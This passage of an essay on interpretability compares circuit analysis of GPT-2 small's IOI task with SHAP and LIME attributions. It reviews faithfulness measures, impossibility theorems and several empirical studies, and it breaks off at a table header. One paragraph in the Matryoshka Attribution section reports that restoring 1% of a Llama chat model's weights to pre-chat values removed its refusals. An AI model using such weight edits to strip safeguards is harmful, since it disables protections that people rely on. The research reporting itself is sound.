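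On the IOI task, Saurez and colleagues found that the query had the largest share in the name movers and the key in the S-inhibition heads. The first result fits Wang and colleagues' account, because the S-inhibition heads write at the final "to", where the name movers form their queries. The second is harder to interpret, because S-inhibition heads pass on a signal, and what a head passes on depends on its values. The split may miss most of what these heads do, though, since the payoff measures only a head's direct contribution to the answer and they affect the answer mainly through the name movers.

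### One formal language for LIME and circuits

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a more general way to state what an explanation claims. They treat the explanation as a small causal model, a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. A mapping connects the network's internal states to the values of these variables. The explanation is exact if, for every intervention i that the mapping covers,

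τ( Solve(Lᵢ) ) = Solve( H_ω(i) )

Here L is the network and H is the small model. "Solve" means running a model to get the values of all its variables. The map τ translates the network's state into H's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on H. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same values as making the corresponding change in H.

For the IOI task, the small model could have three variables: the prompt, the repeated name and the answer. The explanation would state which activations hold the repeated name. To test it, a researcher could take those activations from a prompt in which Mary gives the drink and patch them into the prompt in which John does. Under the small model, the answer should change to "John", so the explanation fails if the network still answers "Mary". Geiger and colleagues call this operation an interchange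 intervention and describe activation patching and path patching as versions of it.

Geiger and colleagues represent LIME with only two variables, the input and the output. They measure its faithfulness as the average distance between the network's outputs and the linear model's outputs over a set of similar inputs. (Unlike the LIME software, their formula gives these inputs equal weight.) Nothing in the linear model corresponds to a state inside the network, which LIME's developers present as an advantage. Geiger and colleagues, however, conclude that LIME provides no meaningful information about the causal structure between input and output.

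In this framework, a causal model of the IOI task that passed every intervention, including changes to the prompt, would also predict the network's outputs for the changed prompts. But a model that predicts the outputs can still fail interventions on the network's internals, as Lyu and colleagues' sorting algorithms illustrate. Most published circuits don't meet the standard of passing every intervention. A list of 26 heads isn't a causal model in this sense until someone specifies what information the heads carry.

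Exact agreement is unrealistic for real networks, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate versions. The researcher chooses how to measure the similarity of two states, how often to make each intervention, and how to summarise the results. LIME's fidelity and the logit difference both fit this scheme, so the two kinds of test can be written in the same form. However, a score over changed prompts still measures something different from a score over changed activations.

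### What SHAP scores can't guarantee

People often use word scores to answer "what if" questions, such as whether the output would change if a word were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can't answer such questions reliably. The class includes SHAP and integrated gradients, and two properties define it:

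- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over a baseline, as in Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is what it would get if its own function were the whole model.

For example, suppose a model f has one feature, whose value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. Completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0), so the score is zero whenever the two outputs are equal, whether the output is rising, falling or flat near 1. Changing f(0) changes the score without affecting the model's behaviour near 1. For any behaviour near the input and any score, the general proof constructs a model that has both.

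The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, for every behavior under consideration within that range, there must be a possible model that behaves that way there and follows a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

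Under these conditions, anyone who uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of accepting the first behaviour when the model has it, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting the first behaviour when the model has the second behaviour. Both are worst-case values over all allowed models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

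A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In one simple family of models, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction for the output at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME, which isn't complete and so falls outside the theorem, did much better than chance on some tabular tasks, but no method did so on images. They didn't test the methods on text.

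The theorem doesn't apply directly to words that are either present or absent, because such a feature has only two values and deletion is both the baseline and the change of interest. Even so, a word's SHAP score doesn't determine how much deleting it changes the output. In the invented three-word example, the first "John" has a Shapley value of 0.17, but deleting it lowers the logit difference by 2. A second model, in which the three words always contribute 2.17, 0.17 and 0.67 whichever others are present, would get the same SHAP scores, but deleting that "John" would lower its logit difference by only 0.17.

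Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. For a single feature, they show that n random tests detect a change in output of at least ε with probability

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

without false alarms, where δ is the range tested and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tests give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features, and their example with ten features takes about 20,000. For the IOI task, direct questions can be much cheaper. To find out whether the model would still prefer "Mary" if Peter gave the drink, we can simply run that prompt.

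Activation patching is a direct test of the same kind, whereas EAP-IG only estimates the result of patching. The theorem doesn't cover EAP-IG's scores, because they needn't add up to the total change in output, but that doesn't make them more reliable. The directness of patching is probably the strongest theoretical argument for circuit methods that use it, although it is equally an argument for changing words directly instead of reading SHAP scores.

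Other impossibility results have different causes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models rely on different ones. This result matters less for explaining one fixed model, such as GPT-2 small, than for explaining what any well-trained model would do.

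### High scores for irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang and João Marques-Silva object that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. The ranking can go wrong, for example, in a small invented model that outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is present, regardless of feature 2. If feature 1 is absent, the output is 4 without feature 2 and 0 with it.

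Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature the only nonzero score. Suppose a model has two features and we want to explain its output when both are present. Feature 1 alone guarantees that output, so feature 2 is irrelevant. Let the payoff be the model's average output over the unknown features, with presence and absence equally likely. The payoff is 1.5 with neither feature known, 1 with only feature 1 known, 0.5 with only feature 2 known, and 1 with both known. Feature 1 contributes −0.5 if added first and 0.5 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 contributes −1 if added first and 0 if added second, so its Shapley value is −0.5.

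Bilodeau and colleagues cite two earlier papers with related examples. These show that SHAP can give large scores to completely irrelevant features when the payoff uses the conditional distribution of the missing features, as Lundberg and Lee's definition does.

One reply is that the scores are correct but measure something else. Feature 2 does affect the output when feature 1 is missing, and Shapley's formula counts those cases on purpose. Another is to keep the formula but set the payoff to 1 if the known features guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. In the example, feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. But this is hardly practical for a language model, because proving that a few words guarantee the answer would mean checking every possible replacement for the other words. The objection is therefore strongest against reading SHAP scores as a list of the words the prediction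 needed.

### Several circuits for one model

Different models can have the same SHAP scores. Circuit analysis has a different problem, because several explanations can fit the same model. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* describes earlier work showing that different circuits within a network can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and investigates when this happens.

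"Which Circuit is it?", a series of online posts, examines the problem in a network so small that one can try every circuit. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several circuits give the right output for all four inputs. According to *poking and editing the circuits*, comparing inputs and outputs couldn't show which of the two leading candidates, circuits 34 and 44, was the better explanation.

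*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* divides the network into the candidate circuit and everything else, then exchanges activations between a clean and a corrupted input. Two of its tests check whether the clean circuit restores the answer in a corrupted network, and whether a corrupted circuit destroys it in a clean one. Several candidates scored perfectly on both. The other two tests focus on the rest of the network, and there circuit 34 scored clearly higher than the others. However, these results only settled which neurons belong in the circuit, because versions with different connections between those neurons all had the same scores, even when neither of two versions contained the other.

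A network this small can't show how common the problem is in language models. Some of the tied circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism, which would be less troubling than if they were rival mechanisms. Still, GPT-2 small has far more connections and has backup heads, so there is no reason to expect fewer ties there. Shapley values are unique for a given payoff, but circuit analysis has no comparable guarantee. A good faithfulness score shows that a circuit is adequate but doesn't rule out other adequate circuits.

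### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a definition of faithfulness that might apply to both kinds of explanation. An explanation is faithful, for a chosen set of interventions and a chosen tolerance ξ, if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: its scores predict the effect of each intervention to within ξ.
- Validity: the model's training prepared it for the altered states that the interventions create.

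The interventions can change the input or the internal activations. When an intervention removes several words, the predicted drop in the output is the sum of their scores. The table shows the average error of these predictions in the three-word example.

| Words removed | Shapley values | Fit with LIME's weights | Deleting one word at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.00 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Two | 1.33 | 0.42 | 2.67 |
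| All three | 0 | 2.37 | 6.00 |

Each method wins once. Asking which scores are most faithful therefore has no answer until someone decides which removals matter.

The agreement condition also applies to connection scores, because they predict the effect of patching. In the earlier example with a levelled-off output, EAP-IG's prediction was off by 0.4. For a circuit without scores, the prediction is simply that replacing everything outside it changes nothing. Doing this for the IOI circuit lowered the mean logit difference by 13%, or about 0.46, so the circuit meets the condition on average if ξ is half a logit. Miller and colleagues found much larger errors on many single prompts.

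Validity is a more difficult condition to meet. Madsen and colleagues say that SHAP, as usually applied, fails it because the replacement values are unlike anything in the training data. Steerling-8B, built by their employer, Guide Labs, learned to fill in masked text, so its training data included masked words. The condition clearly favours models trained this way, but the weakness it identifies is real. Circuit explanations share that weakness, since GPT-2 small's training included neither half-deleted sentences nor patched activations.

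Under a strict reading of the definition, most SHAP scores and most circuits for GPT-2 small would fail. A looser reading seems more useful. Madsen and colleagues accept changes to their model's internal concepts if the new values stay within the range the model normally produces. Patching in activations from another prompt meets that standard for each activation separately, but not for the combination. Setting a head's output to zero may not meet it at all. Among changes to the input words, swapping one name for another comes closest.

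## Experiments that intervene on a model's internal parts

Two studies of GPT-2 small come close to comparing circuits with SHAP. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) applies measures designed for word scores to a circuit but doesn't test SHAP. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) checks SHAP by intervening inside the model, but uses it to score internal features instead of words.

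### Six heads from the IOI circuit

Mahale wrote 50 IOI prompts from 25 pairs of names and two templates. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name on all of them, with a mean difference of 3.36. The corrupted prompts swap the two names, which changes the correct answer, for example from "Mary" to "John". The logit difference, still calculated as the original answer minus the other name, averages −3.53 on these prompts.

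Mahale scored each of the 144 heads by activation patching:

effect = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupt)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupt)]

where LD is the logit difference. A head scores 0% if patching leaves the corrupt run's logit difference unchanged and 100% if it restores the clean run's. The top six heads were 9.9 (17.4%), 8.10 (12.3%), 7.3 (10.3%), 10.6 (8.9%), 9.6 (6.3%) and 10.0 (6.2%), which add up to 61.4%. All six belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, although Mahale labels 10.0 a backup and they counted it among the three main name movers.

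To judge these six heads as an explanation, Mahale adapted ERASER's two measures:

sufficiency = sum of the cited heads' contributions / LD(clean)

comprehensiveness = 1 − LD(cited heads ablated) / LD(clean)

Higher scores are better here for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, whereas in ERASER a lower sufficiency score is better. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is high only if both are high. Mahale compared the circuit with six heads chosen by how concentrated their attention was, and with six random heads.

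| Heads cited | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top six by patching | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Chosen by attention | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Mahale emphasises that the circuit's F1 is 75% higher than the attention baseline's, but it is only 0.4 percentage points higher than that of random heads. The circuit also has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three, 6.8 points below random heads. Its comprehensiveness had a standard deviation of 17.3 points over the 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2.4, so the choice of prompts alone probably does not explain the gap.

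Mahale attributes the low comprehensiveness to backup heads, which take over when the name movers are missing. This could well explain why ablating the circuit does so little damage, but not why ablating six random heads does more.

The random set may have been unusual. Mahale writes that the other 138 heads account for the remaining 38.6% of the effect, so six average heads should account for about 4%. Sufficiency has a smaller denominator, which roughly doubles this to 9%, still far below the 46.7% in the table. A single draw that included an important head could produce such a figure, since head 9.9 alone would contribute about 36%. This is only a guess, because Mahale doesn't report how many random sets the baseline used. Mahale also doesn't specify the ablation method, and Miller and colleagues showed that this choice can change a circuit's score considerably.

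### What 100% sufficiency means here

Mahale's sufficiency measure adds up the effects of patching one head at a time, and this sum may not equal the effect of running the heads together. If two heads could each restore the right answer alone, for example, their effects would add up to 200%. Mahale didn't test whether the six heads can do the task alone, which is what a reader who knows ERASER or the usual circuit tests would take 100% sufficiency to mean.

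The 100% sufficiency figure is also hard to reconcile with the six heads' combined effect of 61.4%. The effect formula divides by the gap between the clean and corrupt runs, which is 3.36 + 3.53 = 6.89, while sufficiency divides by 3.36 alone. The combined effect is 0.614 × 6.89, or about 4.23 logits, and dividing this by 3.36 gives 126%. Mahale reports exactly 100.0%, with a standard deviation of zero over 50 prompts. A sum of measured effects would normally vary from prompt to prompt, so the code may cap each value at 100%. The paper doesn't mention a cap, so this is an inference from the numbers. If this is right, the perfect score means only that the six separate effects were large.

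Another result suggests that F1 is a poor guide to which heads belong in the circuit. Head 10.10 was not among the six heads but appeared in 82% of the cases Mahale classed as failures. Adding it lowered F1 from 36.0% to 34.4%. If sufficiency stayed at 100%, comprehensiveness must have fallen to about 21%, so ablating seven heads did slightly less damage than ablating six. Mahale concludes that the extra head is redundant. The difference is small, but selecting heads by F1 would leave out a head that is active on many prompts.

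Mahale also reports no correlation between the model's confidence and the explanation's faithfulness, measured only by comprehensiveness (r = 0.009). With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.29, so a modest correlation in either direction remains possible.

In the last part of the study, Mahale turns the circuit into sentences. A fixed template produced "The model predicts 'Mary' because L9H9 and L9H6 attend to it with high attention". A language model given the same data wrote longer explanations with exact attention percentages. On 30 prompts, the template scored 60% for quality and the language model 99%. But the score only measures whether the text mentions particular heads, attention percentages, the prediction and both names. The template couldn't score above 60% because it left out the percentages and the subject's name. A false explanation that mentioned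 every item could get full marks. Mahale acknowledges that no people rated the explanations.

The study can't show whether a circuit is more faithful than SHAP or LIME. Mahale lists the absence of SHAP and integrated gradients as a limitation, and the attention baseline can't substitute for them because it also selects heads rather than words.

### SHAP scores for internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP using one-sentence film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder to represent GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 7 as 32,768 features, most of them inactive for any one sentence. They then trained two probes, small classifiers that use the features at the last token to predict whether a review is positive or negative. A linear probe got 76% of reviews right, and a small neural network (an MLP) with access to only 116 of the features got 74%.

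SHAP treated the features as players and the probe's output, before conversion to a probability, as the payoff. An absent feature took its values from 100 background sentences. To check the scores, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 small and measured the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" at the end of the review. They either set the feature to zero (ablation) or added an amount scaled to its usual activity (steering). They compared each result with a run that passed through the autoencoder unedited, so that the autoencoder's own errors wouldn't count as effects of the edit.

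They tested whether features with larger scores have larger effects (importance) and whether features with positive scores push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" (direction). The table shows rank correlations over all 116 features for steering at the last token. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

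| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| SHAP, MLP probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, MLP probe | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input, MLP probe | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP therefore gave some information about which features matter but, on average, none about the direction of their effects. Even the importance correlation for the MLP probe fell to 0.210 and was no longer significant when the researchers steered at every token instead of only the last. They also drew ten random samples of 20 features, and no result remained significant after correction. This is weak evidence against SHAP because 20 features are too few to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.25. For the linear probe, the average correlation across the ten samples was 0.264, almost the same as with all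 116 features.

The three attribution methods agreed with one another much more than with the interventions' results. For the MLP probe, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence of faithfulness, which seems right. The methods explained the same probe with the same background sentences, so they could easily share errors. For the linear probe, they are algebraically identical, so they agree perfectly no matter how badly they predict the interventions' results.

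### Why the direction result may be misleading

The scores in the table are averages over many sentences. For the linear probe, the SHAP score of a feature in one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in the background. Averaged over the evaluated sentences, this becomes

average score = weight × (average in the evaluated sentences − average in the background)

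Both sets of sentences are random samples of the same reviews, so a feature's average activation should be nearly equal in the two sets, and which average is higher depends largely on chance. If a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50 in the background, its score is −0.04 when its average in the evaluated sentences is 0.48, and 0.04 when that average is 0.52. The feature favours a positive review in both cases. We should therefore expect near-zero correlations for direction for the linear probe, even if SHAP explains every sentence correctly. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and they predicted direction better than any other scores in the table.

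Xie and Al-Moubayed's results for single sentences fit this reading. They ablated features in 100 sentences and compared each sentence's own SHAP scores with the averaged ones, counting only features active in that sentence. For direction, the sentence's own scores were better but still weak, with mean correlations of 0.14 (linear probe) and 0.09 (MLP probe), against −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores.

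For importance, single-sentence scores did far better across all features, mainly because they show which features are active, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. Among active features, the averaged scores did better for the MLP probe (0.37 against 0.08), and there was no clear difference for the linear probe. Anyone who averages SHAP scores over many IOI prompts should also check importance and direction separately.

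A second problem is that SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose to measure GPT-2's output because they wanted to know which features affect the language model. But a feature can help a probe predict a review's sentiment without affecting GPT-2's choice of next word. For a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score on a single sentence is the change in the probe's output when the feature is set to its background average. That score is exact for the probe, so the low correlations must have another cause, such as the averaging, the different kinds of edit or the switch from the probe to GPT-2. Researchers could avoid the switch by applying SHAP to GPT-2's logit difference.

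Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 200 pairs of sentences by editing the text, so that they knew which words had changed the sentiment. In 100 pairs they deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment, and in the other 100 they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They tested how well SHAP separated the features whose activation had changed from randomly chosen ones. Its ROC-AUC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction for 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions, so the poor result for deletions doesn't mean that GPT-2 ignored them.

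The results suggest that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. However, the insertions added a whole clause at the end of the sentence, where the researchers measured the features, whereas the deleted words could be anywhere. Deleting the inserted clause would show whether the difference comes from the clause's position or from the kind of edit.

### Networks with a known circuit

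Mahale treats the published IOI circuit as the true explanation of how GPT-2 small does the task. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) give reasons to doubt this in *InterpBench*. They patched each of GPT-2 small's components on 10,000 IOI prompts. On average, this changed the model's answer 2.8% of the time for components in the circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, but some components outside had larger effects than some inside. They left out the first MLP layer, which isn't in the circuit, although patching it changed the answer almost every time.

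One alternative is to build a network whose circuit is known from the start. *Tracr* (2023) describes software that turns a short program into a transformer that runs it. Miller and colleagues used a tiny model of this kind to compare ablations. Such models are tidier than trained ones, and an interpretability method might exploit this, so *Tracr* recommends treating success on them as a minimum requirement, not full validation.

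Gupta and colleagues tried to make transformers with known circuits more realistic by training them. They assigned each step of a chosen circuit to particular heads or MLPs, then repeatedly replaced activations with those from another input. If the replaced part belonged to the circuit, the transformer had to respond as the circuit would; otherwise, its output had to stay the same. Without the second rule, parts outside the circuit performed some of its computation. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers trained this way, including a six-layer one for a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

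Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to test five methods for finding circuits: ACDC, plain EAP, EAP with integrated gradients, and two versions of Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts of a model to keep. ACDC did significantly better than plain EAP and both versions of Subnetwork Probing. A randomly chosen ACDC result was higher than a randomly chosen plain EAP result about 91% of the time. Against EAP with integrated gradients, the figure was 56%, a small advantage that was not significant. They call these two methods equally good, but 16 models are too few to rule out a moderate difference. They also found that the trained models had very small gradients, which may have put plain EAP at an unusual disadvantage.

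The correct circuits didn't always pass the usual test of sufficiency. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the correct circuit with average activations, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On the two tasks with numerical answers, it was 53% and 0%. The 0% is partly due to a strict definition of a correct answer, since about 84% of the answers were within 0.25 of the right value.

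Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many parts at once puts the model in an unfamiliar state. Their training also replaced only one part outside the circuit at a time, so other parts could have learned to act as backups. They later replaced several at once to discourage this. Whatever the cause, a circuit that scores below 100%, such as the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues reported 87%, isn't necessarily missing anything.

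A method that does well on faithfulness in one model can fail to find the true circuit in another. Patching each connection individually was among the best methods on CMD for GPT-2 small. But in the small IOI model that Mueller and colleagues trained, its ROC-AUC was only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.72, so the low score looks systematic, not just noisy. Patching whole components with EAP's gradient shortcut had a similarly low ROC-AUC of 0.30.

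### Methods missing from the tests

Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Mueller and colleagues included SHAP or LIME in these tests. More recently, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared patching, gradient methods and methods that learn which components to keep, but it also left out SHAP and LIME.

Their own method belongs to the last group. At each training step, it picks a random number of components to keep and gives each component a setting between 0 and 1, so that the settings add up to that number. It then uses these settings to blend each component's output with its output on another prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the model still gives its original answer. This produces a ranking of components that should work for circuits of any size.

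The method led the MIB leaderboard when Arora and colleagues published the paper, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score appears to be CPR, which would mean these circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full models do. A random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25. Because CPR gives little weight to small circuits, Arora and colleagues add compactness, which measures how often the right answer scores higher than the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight.

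Researchers also applied the method to a model's weights. Restoring 1% of the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model to their values before chat training stopped it from refusing requests and left its other abilities intact. SHAP and LIME scores for a prompt's words couldn't identify which weights to change.

Researchers can also test word scores on networks whose workings are known. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four networks by hand, so it was clear how each reached its output. All four solved their tasks perfectly. Hao then tested five attribution methods on them, including integrated gradients and occlusion, which removes one part of the input at a time. None produced the expected explanations.

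SHAP and LIME weren't among the five methods. Occlusion is the closest to them, but it doesn't combine several removals, so its failure doesn't show that they would fail too. The networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time and, in its basic form, has no attention heads. These networks could be used to test SHAP and LIME, but not to compare SHAP and LIME scores with a circuit of attention heads like the one for IOI.

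## Experiments that score words, and one study with human readers

Contextual decomposition can score both the words of a text and the attention heads of a model. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adapted it to transformers in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. In the first version of the paper, they also asked human readers to compare the method's word scores with those of SHAP and LIME.

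### How contextual decomposition works

The method splits every list of numbers inside the model into a relevant part and an irrelevant part that add up to the original. To score a word, it starts with that word's numbers as the relevant part and the other words' numbers as the irrelevant part. It then carries both parts through the model, using a rule at each step to divide the result between them. The relevant part of the final output is the word's score.

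Suppose a step doubles its input and adds 4, and the input has a relevant part of 3 and an irrelevant part of 1. Doubling turns these parts into 6 and 2. The method splits the added 4 in the same 3-to-1 ratio, so the output of 12 has a relevant part of 9 and an irrelevant part of 3.

Attention is harder to divide because it multiplies queries by keys. If the query is 3 relevant plus 1 irrelevant and the key is 2 relevant plus 1 irrelevant, the product is 12. Only 3 × 2 = 6 counts as relevant, and the other 6 counts as irrelevant because it involves at least one irrelevant part. Shapley values would instead share a joint effect among the words involved. The difference matters for the IOI task, because the second "John" affects the answer largely by matching the first. Scoring both as one phrase would give the phrase credit for the match.

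To score a head, Hsu and colleagues usually take the difference between its output and its average output as the relevant part, then follow that difference to the logits or to another head. They build the circuit backwards from the output, one level at a time, and choose by hand how many heads to include at each level.

They tried this on a BERT classifier that reads pathology reports and predicts a Gleason grade, which describes how abnormal prostate tumour tissue looks. They counted each attention head separately at each position in the text. The circuit had 30 heads and recovered 46.0% of the model's output for the correct grade, while 30 random heads recovered 1.3%. Path patching, the method Wang and colleagues used for IOI, found 18 heads that recovered 41.9%. The 12 extra heads could easily account for the difference of 4.1 points, so the result doesn't show that contextual decomposition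 chooses better heads. Contextual decomposition did take about half as long for each level.

The later version tests the method on IOI and two other tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. The method identified the heads in those circuits with an average ROC-AUC of 0.97, and it took seconds where ACDC often took hours. The score measures agreement with the hand-made circuits, so any errors in those circuits make it less informative.

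### What eleven students could tell from the scores

The readers were eleven graduate students at the researchers' institution, all with a background in machine learning research. They looked at film reviews and at news articles from the AGNews dataset. For each kind of text, Hsu and colleagues had an accurate classifier and a deliberately weakened copy of it.

In the first task, the students saw the same text twice, with blue highlights showing the word scores for each classifier, and had to pick the more accurate classifier. Only one of the two classifiers was right about each text. Each student did this for three texts of each kind with each of four methods, for a total of 24 comparisons.

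With SHAP or LIME, the students did about as well as by guessing, or slightly worse. They did better with contextual decomposition. They did equally well overall with integrated gradients, an older method, and did better with it on the news articles, so the study gives no clear reason to prefer contextual decomposition.

With eleven students and three texts, the study collected only 33 answers for each method on each kind of text. If the students had guessed every time, their score would have fallen between about 33% and 67% in 95% of such studies. A method that helped people choose correctly 60% of the time on average could easily have scored close to 50% in this one. All the students saw the same three texts, so one unusual text could also have shifted a method's result considerably.

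In the second task, the students ranked the four methods by how much each made them trust the accurate classifier, using ten texts it had classified correctly. Contextual decomposition had an average rank of 2.1, where 1 is best and random ranking would give 2.5. It did better than SHAP and LIME, and about as well as, or slightly better than, integrated gradients.

Neither task measures faithfulness, because Jacovi and Goldberg's objections to human ratings and to judging explanations by users' performance both apply. The students saw only word scores, not circuits, so their answers can't show whether people find circuits more useful than SHAP or LIME.

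The first version was called *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*. The later version has a new title, and its abstract and list of contributions cover only the circuit results, without mentioning the students.

### Tracing scores through the network

Two newer methods also score words and components by dividing up the model's internal numbers. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the residual stream at each position into one share for each word of the prompt. It then passes the shares through the model, keeping all attention weights and MLP activations at their values from the normal run. It divides each MLP neuron's output among the words according to how strongly each word's share activates the neuron. The shares still add up to the full stream at the end, so the word scores add up to the logit. DePass can also score heads or neurons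 by starting with one share for each of them.

According to Wang and colleagues, the second "John" matters in the IOI circuit mainly because it changes where the name movers attend. DePass keeps the attention weights fixed, so its score for that word should include little of this effect.

Hong and colleagues tested the word scores on IOI prompts and factual questions, using a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They compared DePass with three methods based on attention and three based on gradients. When they masked the top-scoring tokens, the probability of the right answer fell more for DePass than for any other method. When they kept only the top-scoring tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with attention weights slightly ahead. One of the gradient methods, Gradient SHAP, estimates SHAP values, but the comparison did not include KernelSHAP or LIME.

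DePass can also show which words activate an internal feature. Hong and colleagues trained a probe to detect a direction in the model's activations associated with untruthful answers, then masked the words that contributed most to that direction. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 57.5% of factual prompts correctly, but 10.2% when the prompt included false information. Masking the words DePass identified raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that applies the probe to each token directly. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the two exceptions were both Qwen models on multiple-choice questions.

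*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) instead works backwards through the model. Its method, LTP, starts with the direction in the final stream that raises the answer's logit, then finds the direction at each earlier position that would raise the same logit. A word's or component's score is how far its contribution points in that direction. LTP computes all the scores with one forward and one backward pass, and needs no second prompt. Unlike DePass, it also traces effects through the queries and keys, so it can credit a word for changing where a head attends.

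They tested word scores on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model by replacing tokens' embeddings with zeros. Higher values in the table are better. Each value is how much of the answer's probability remained when they kept the top-scoring tokens, minus how much remained when they removed those tokens, summarised over different numbers of tokens.

| Method | Factual prompts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
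|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

DePass did worse than random scores on the film reviews. It also no longer outperformed attention on the factual prompts, although both studies took these from the same dataset. The studies used different models and removal rules, and each group was testing its own method, so it is unclear which result is more typical. The main comparison again left out SHAP and LIME.

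Jantsch and colleagues calculated the same kind of score for heads and MLP neurons. LTP scored highest on the factual prompts, at 123.5. The score exceeds 100 because the kept components made the answer more probable than the full model did. On IOI, LTP scored 86.9, while ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9. Removing the top components destroyed the answer almost completely for every method except random ranking, so that half of the test barely distinguishes the other methods.

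We can't tell from 123.5 and 28.1 whether components explain the factual answers better than words do, because a tenth of a short prompt is one or two tokens, while a tenth of this model's heads and neurons is tens of thousands of components. Word scores were also most accurate when LTP gave 50–70% of the weight to the paths that carry content, while component scores were most accurate at about 20%. Jantsch and colleagues used 50% for both.

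Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with actual activation patching for all 1,024 heads on the IOI task. The scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. However, LTP explains only the logit of the right answer, and they acknowledge that it misses heads that work by suppression, such as the negative name movers.

### SHAP and LIME on current models

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested SHAP and LIME on a new kind of language model that gives a probability for each listed option instead of writing an answer. These models suit both methods because they already output numbers and each run is fast. Running 512 partly deleted copies of the input took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models, but would take 4 to 41 minutes on a model that writes out its answers.

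The main test of faithfulness used 100 texts and the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters. Some texts were sentence pairs, and the model predicted whether the second sentence followed from the first. The others were computer-generated notes about emergency patients, and the model predicted how urgent each case was. The table shows comprehensiveness, the average drop in probability after deleting the top-scoring words.

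| Method | Sentence pairs, three options | Sentence pairs, yes or no | Patient notes, three options | Patient notes, yes or no |
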